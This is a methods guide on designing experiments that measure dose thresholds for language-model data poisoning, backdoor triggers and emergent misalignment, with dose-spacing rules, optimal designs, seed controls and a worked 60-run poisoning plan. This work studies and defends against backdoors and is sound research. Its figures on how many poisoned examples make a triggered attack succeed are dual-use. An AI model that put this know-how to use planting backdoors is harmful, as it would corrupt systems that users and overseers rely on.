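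Slow learning can also produce a gap. If a researcher changes the dose before the model has finished responding to the last one, the response will lag whether the dose is rising or falling, even when only one state is stable. Staying longer at each dose shrinks this gap, whereas the gap in the equation above would remain.

Rao and colleagues came closest to this experiment with emergent misalignment, although they alternated between all-risky and all-safe advice instead of varying the dose. At first they seemed to find strong hysteresis, because about 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers in their dataset were much longer than the risky ones. After they shortened the safe answers to match, the risky advice misaligned the model again.

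## Designing a study that could support a threshold claim

A researcher can look for problems like Rao and colleagues' mismatched answer lengths before training any models, when they are cheap to fix. A study that aims to support a threshold claim has five steps:

1. State which kind of threshold the study will test for.
2. Fix the metric, the cut-off and the criterion.
3. Screen a wide range of doses, each a fixed multiple of the one before.
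4. Put closely spaced doses, and most of the runs, inside the bracket that the screen finds.
5. Confirm the result on fresh runs.

### Fixing the claim and the measurements

The doses a study should test depend on which of the four meanings of "threshold" it claims. A criterion crossing needs doses near the point where the response passes the chosen level. A kink needs at least three doses on each side of the bend, because two doses determine a line and a third is needed to check whether the response follows it. A steep sigmoid needs doses within the rise. A jump also needs doses there, and a defensible limit on how steep a smooth curve could be.

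Before the first run, the researcher should also write down the test questions, the judge model, the sampling temperature, the dose axis and the smooth curve against which they will test for a break. Each choice left open makes it more likely that they will mistake noise for a threshold. Someone who tries five independent analyses, each with a 5% false-positive rate, has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Analyses of the same answers overlap, so the real figure is lower but still above 5%.

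### Screening widely, then zooming in

If each dose is double the last, nine doses cover the range from 4 to 1,024 bad examples. Sixty doses evenly spaced over that range would be about 17 examples apart, too widely spaced to show how corruption changes within the transition that Lelle found with a coarse sweep followed by a fine one.

Lan, Banerjee and Michailidis (2009), in *Change-point estimation under adaptive sampling*, worked out how to divide observations between two such stages to locate a jump. In a single stage, doubling the number of observations halves the error. With a second stage concentrated around the first estimate, doubling the total cuts the error to almost a quarter. They recommend an equal split, with 35 to 50 observations per stage, and even spacing in the first stage when the total is small. Their method assumes that a jump exists, so it can't test whether there is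 one.

To estimate the dose at which a curve crosses a chosen criterion, Tang, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Two-Stage Plans for Estimating a Threshold Value of a Regression Function*, recommend using 25% of the samples in the first stage. They take the rest at doses inside a wide confidence interval for the crossing, such as a 99% interval. In both stages they use the best-fitting curve that never decreases, without assuming a formula for its shape. An earlier version of the method fitted a straight line in the second stage, and its confidence intervals often missed the true crossing when the curve bent sharply nearby.

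The final step needs fresh runs because the researcher picks the most striking feature of the earlier data, and the size of that feature is partly luck. Suppose the true response rises by 10 points between each pair of neighboring doses, and noise gives each measured rise a standard deviation of 11 points. The largest of eight measured rises will typically be about 26 points. New runs at the same two doses would show a rise of about 10 points on average.

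### How closely to space the doses

To distinguish a smooth transition of width w from a jump between floor and ceiling, the study needs several doses within that width, because only a smooth curve gives intermediate responses there.

If the doses are Δ apart, any interval of width w inside the grid contains at least w/Δ of them, rounded down. To guarantee k doses inside the transition, the researcher therefore needs

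Δ ≤ w/k.

Three doses within a transition of width w is a sensible minimum. One intermediate response rules out a single jump from floor to ceiling, but not two smaller jumps. Three doses begin to show how the response rises. Covering a bracket of width B at a spacing of w/3 takes 3B/w + 1 doses, including both ends.

The table shows the expected responses for a logistic curve in the least favorable case, with its midpoint halfway between two doses.

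| Spacing | Response at the two nearest doses | Response at the next two |
|---|---|---|
| 2w | 1% and 99% | 0% and 100% |
| w | 10% and 90% | 0.1% and 99.9% |
| w/2 | 25% and 75% | 4% and 96% |
| w/3 | 32% and 68% | 10% and 90% |

At a spacing of 2w, no realistic number of runs would separate this curve from a jump.

On a logarithmic axis, the rule applies to ratios. If the dose grows by a factor of W during the transition, neighboring doses should differ by a factor of at most W^(1/3). Doses that double at each step therefore resolve only transitions that span a factor of eight or more. The transitions in Lelle's two Qwen models spanned factors of 2.0 and 3.6, so neighboring doses should differ by factors of at most 1.26 and 1.53, respectively.

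If a transition is narrower than three examples, the rule requires doses less than one example apart, so a researcher can at best test every whole number of examples.

### The two most efficient doses

Suppose a researcher already knows that the curve is a logistic from 0% to 100% and wants only its midpoint m and slope b. Cui (2022), in *D-optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies*, derives the doses that make the joint confidence region for the two parameters as small as possible. The best design puts half of the observations at each of two doses,

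x = m ± 1.5434/b,

where the expected responses are 17.6% and 82.4%. These doses lie about 0.35 transition widths on either side of the midpoint.

They are a compromise. The precision of the fit depends on the product

R₁(1 − R₁) · R₂(1 − R₂) · (x₁ − x₂)²,

where R₁ and R₂ are the expected responses at the two doses. Moving the doses apart increases the last factor, because a longer baseline gives a better slope. But it also moves the responses toward 0% and 100%, where nearly every answer is the same and the other factors shrink toward zero. Differences between runs don't change the best doses if the correlation ρ between answers from the same run is the same at every dose.

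Two doses can't test the curve's shape, because a straight line or a step can fit two averages as well as a logistic does. The best doses also depend on values the study is meant to estimate. If the guessed midpoint is wrong by half a transition width, the design needs about twice as many runs for the same precision. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) therefore recommends repeating the calculation for other plausible curves. The two efficient doses are most useful at the end of a study, once a denser grid has tested the shape.

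If the floor and ceiling are also unknown, the best design has four doses. For a Hill curve with a continuous response, *Simple, robust and near optimal designs* (Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider, 2026) gives a design with a quarter of the observations at each dose: zero, the highest feasible dose, and the doses that produce 26% and 74% of the rise from floor to ceiling. Averaged over a wide range of possible curves, this design is only 47% efficient, so it needs about twice as many observations as a design tailored to each curve.

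They recommend ten doses instead. The zero dose and the maximum each get 19.6% of the observations, and the eight doses between them get 7.6% each. The nonzero doses increase by a factor of 2.7 at each step. This design has an average efficiency of 73%. All their designs do poorly on very steep curves, which are the kind a threshold claim is about. They suggest a pilot study when the researcher knows little about the curve.

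### Fixed grids and adaptive placement

Psychophysicists have a similar problem when they measure how strong a stimulus must be for a person to detect it. Some test a fixed grid of intensities, while others use adaptive methods, which choose each new intensity based on the person's answers so far. *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs* (2022) describes the simplest adaptive method, which makes the next stimulus weaker or stronger depending on the last few answers.

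More elaborate methods update a probability distribution over possible curves after each answer. According to *NEST* (2024), QUEST runs the next test at the most probable threshold, while Psi chooses the intensity that should reduce uncertainty the most. QUEST+, a later version of QUEST, accepts more than two outcomes, so a researcher could sort misalignment rates into bands and give it the band for each training run.

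Adaptive methods can save a lot of trials. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated tests of 60 to 120 trials. When detection improved steadily with intensity, the adaptive methods had a median bias below 1%, compared with more than 3.5% for a fixed grid. With 120 trials, the two best methods were 3.6 times as precise as the grid.

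They also simulated people whose performance rose and then fell, like the German backdoor rate in Clarke and colleagues' experiment. When the methods assumed that performance could only rise, all of them, including the fixed grid, had median biases above 4,000%. Allowing for a fall brought the bias below 5%. With 120 trials, the best methods performed no worse if they allowed for a fall when there was none.

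Fully adaptive dose placement suits training runs less well than experiments on people. A person answers in seconds, but a training run may take hours or days, and a laboratory can train many models at once. Waiting for each result before choosing the next dose would waste that capacity. Adaptive methods also save the most trials when only one parameter is unknown. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* points out that estimating two or more parameters well takes more trials than estimating one. A method that assumes a logistic curve also concentrates doses where they are most informative about a logistic, which leaves few elsewhere to reveal a different shape.

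A reasonable compromise is to run two or three batches, each with a fixed grid. The researcher should write down the rule for choosing the second batch before seeing the first batch's results, so that the bootstrap test can simulate the whole procedure.

### How many answers to collect from each run

Suppose a run costs c_run, each answer costs c_ans, and the researcher trains k runs and collects n answers from each. The total cost is k(c_run + n·c_ans). By the design effect, the variance of the average is proportional to (1/k)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Multiplying the two removes k, and the product is smallest at

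n = √[(c_run/c_ans) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

*Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (Candel and van Breukelen, 2026) uses this formula to choose the number of patients in each therapy group. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* (A’Hern, 2021) applies the same reasoning to repeated samples from one patient.

If a run uses as much of the budget as 1,000 answers and ρ is 0.1, the best number of answers per run is √9,000, or about 95. The table gives the best number for other values.

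| Correlation ρ | Run costs 100 answers | Run costs 1,000 answers | Run costs 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 315 | 995 |
| 0.05 | 44 | 138 | 436 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 95 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 48 | 153 |

The number of answers per run doesn't need to be exact. At a cost ratio of 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, collecting 60 answers instead of 95 raises the cost of a given precision by only 2%, and collecting 400 raises it by 19%. Collecting 1,000 raises it by 68%, and that money would be better spent on more runs.

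Researchers rarely know ρ in advance. Candel and van Breukelen plan for the largest plausible value, which guarantees the intended power at any smaller one. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, warn that this can make a study larger than necessary and suggest estimating ρ from published values or a pilot. ρ may also change with the dose. Near the baseline, runs may differ little and bad answers are rare, so a claim about low doses can justify collecting several hundred answers per run.

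### A plan for 60 runs

Suppose a researcher adds poisoned examples to a fixed clean set of several thousand and wants to show that the transition is less than 12 examples wide. Each run provides 95 answers to test prompts that contain the trigger. In the screen, the attack almost never succeeds at 16 poisoned examples and almost always succeeds at 32.

| Stage | Poisoned examples | Runs |
|---|---|---|
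| Screen | 0 | 3 |
| Screen | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 | 1 each, 9 in all |
| Dense grid | 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 30 and 32 | 4 each, 36 in all |
| Size control | 0, with 32 extra clean examples | 4 |
| Confirmation | 21 and 27 | 4 each, 8 in all |

Doses in the dense grid are two examples apart, so at least three fall inside any transition six or more examples wide. The researcher tests the width claim on these 36 runs alone, because the screen's results were used in choosing their doses.

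To calculate the power, let E be the number of independent answers that one run is worth. With n = 95 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 10.4, so E is 95/10.4, or 9.1. When the doses are symmetric around the midpoint, the relative standard error of the fitted width is approximately

1 / √(E · Σ R(1 − R)[b(x − m)]²),

where the sum runs over all 36 runs. For a true width of 8 examples and a midpoint of 24, the sum is 10.1 and the standard error is about 10% of the width. The study then has a 97% chance of producing a 95% confidence interval that excludes a width of 12.

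| Change to the plan or its assumptions | Power |
|---|---|
| None: true width 8, tested against 12, ρ = 0.1 | 97% |
| The true midpoint is 20 instead of 24 | 93% |
| Only two runs per dose in the dense grid | 74% |
| ρ is 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 62% |
| The study tests against a width of 10 instead of 12 | 55% |

These figures assume a logistic curve, a success rate that goes from 0% to 100%, the same ρ at every dose, and independent runs. Estimating the floor and ceiling from the same runs would lower the power. A researcher with pilot data should simulate the whole study instead of relying on the formula.

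The confirmation doses, 21 and 27, are the whole numbers closest to Cui's two efficient doses for this curve. They fall between doses on the dense grid, so they also test whether the fitted curve predicts responses at new doses. The curve predicts about 16% at 21 and 84% at 27. These eight runs alone would rule out a width of 12 only about half the time, so they mainly check the fitted curve.

The plan can't establish a jump, but it can limit how wide the transition could be. Suppose the four runs at 22 examples gave no successful attacks and the four at 24 gave only successes. With ρ = 0.1, the true rates would be below about 10% and above about 90%, so the transition would be at most about two examples wide. Testing 23 examples could narrow this further. But if runs are all-or-nothing, ρ is close to 1, and four runs on each side support a much weaker claim.

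The plan also has too few runs at any one dose to show two clusters. A researcher who cares more about all-or-nothing outcomes could move 20 runs from the ends of the dense grid to a dose of 24 examples, but the study would then test the curve's shape less well. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the answers take up less than a tenth of the budget for all 60 runs.

### Controls

Without the right controls, a precise measurement may reflect something other than the amount of bad data. A threshold study should include:

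- **A model trained only on clean data.** It should go through the same fine-tuning as the other models.
- **Clean sets of matched size.** When bad examples come on top of clean ones, some runs should get the same number of extra clean examples instead. When bad examples replace clean ones, some runs should simply leave out the replaced examples, to show what losing them does. The added or substituted clean examples should also match the bad ones in length and format.
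- **Matched training steps.** Every dose should get the same number of updates. Repeating a few doses with training twice as long would show whether the threshold moves.
- **Separate seeds.** One seed should choose the bad examples, another should set the initial weights, and a third should set the data order.
- **High doses.** The screen should continue well past the first rise, and a fraction-based study should go up to 100% bad data, because the response may fall again.

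A backdoor study also needs control prompts. Souly and colleagues tested their models with the trigger, without it, and with a similar-looking phrase. If a model also misbehaves after the similar phrase, it has learned something broader than the intended backdoor.

The best way to assign seeds depends on the aim. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that data sampling and initial weights both affect results markedly. Varying more of these sources at once brought a low-compute estimate closer to the ideal one, with about one fifty-first of the compute the ideal method needs. To estimate the average response, each run should therefore get new values for all its seeds, with none shared between doses.

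To find out why runs differ, the researcher can instead cross the seeds, using four runs per dose to pair each of two draws of bad examples with each of two sets of initial weights. Repeating this at nine doses gives enough comparisons to estimate roughly how much each source contributes to the variation. But runs that share a draw are not independent, so the average response becomes less certain.

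### When each run is a pretraining run

Few laboratories can pretrain a large model 60 times. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, an unusually large set, but tested only three doses because they also varied model size and the amount of clean data.

Training smaller models is the least compute-intensive way to test more doses. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model had about 22 times as many parameters and training tokens as their 600-million-parameter model, so one large run used about as much compute as 470 small ones. Training four small models at each of nine evenly spaced doses from 100 to 250 poisoned documents would take about 8% of the compute of one large run. The doses would be about 19 documents apart, close enough to resolve a transition about 56 documents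 wide.

The large runs can then test a prediction from the small ones. Suppose the attack succeeds in small models with 150 documents but fails with 110. Training four large models at each dose could show whether the same holds at the larger size, but not how wide the transition is. A single large model trained with 150 could show that the attack can succeed at that dose, but a failure might be due to chance.

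Resuming from a checkpoint saves more compute. In their Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues started halfway through pretraining, after 71,000 batches, and trained on poisoned mixtures for only 300 more steps, about 0.2% of a full pretraining run. This shortcut assumes that a half-trained model responds to poison much as a model exposed to it throughout training would. Their main experiments don't test this assumption directly, because the models trained from scratch learned to write gibberish and the resumed ones learned to switch languages.

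Measuring a run at several checkpoints costs little extra, but 20 checkpoints from one run don't replace 20 models.

### The minimum evidence for each claim

The weakest claim in the table below is that a dose has some effect. If all four models at a dose score higher than all four clean models, an exact two-sided test gives p = 0.029. With only three models in each group, the test could not give a p-value that low.

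Claims that doses below a threshold are safe need the most care. Mallik, Sen and colleagues (2011), in *Threshold estimation based on a p-value framework in dose-response and regression settings*, estimate the dose at which a response leaves its baseline. They test at each dose whether the response still equals the baseline, then fit a step to the p-values, which are scattered at doses below the threshold and close to zero at doses above it. This method estimates where the threshold is but doesn't guarantee that lower doses have no effect, because a small study can miss a weak effect.

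| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| An effect exists at this dose | At least four runs at the dose and four on matched clean data, with a significant difference when each run counts as one observation |
| The effect passes X% between these doses | A level X fixed in advance, and several runs at each dose. The confidence interval lies entirely below X at one dose and entirely above it at the other |
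| The transition is narrower than w | Doses at most w/3 apart across the rise, a measured floor and ceiling, and an upper confidence limit for the width that is below w |
| Single runs are all-or-nothing | About 20 or more runs at one dose near the middle of the rise, forming two clusters on a continuous measure |
| There is a discontinuity | Dense doses and a break that beats the best smooth curve in the bootstrap test, plus a limit on the smooth curve's slope that comes from outside the data |
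| Doses below this are safe | A stated tolerable effect, and upper confidence limits below it at this dose and at several lower ones, on prompts that include the cues from training. Limiting the share of corrupted runs to 5% takes 59 runs at a dose without a single corrupted one |
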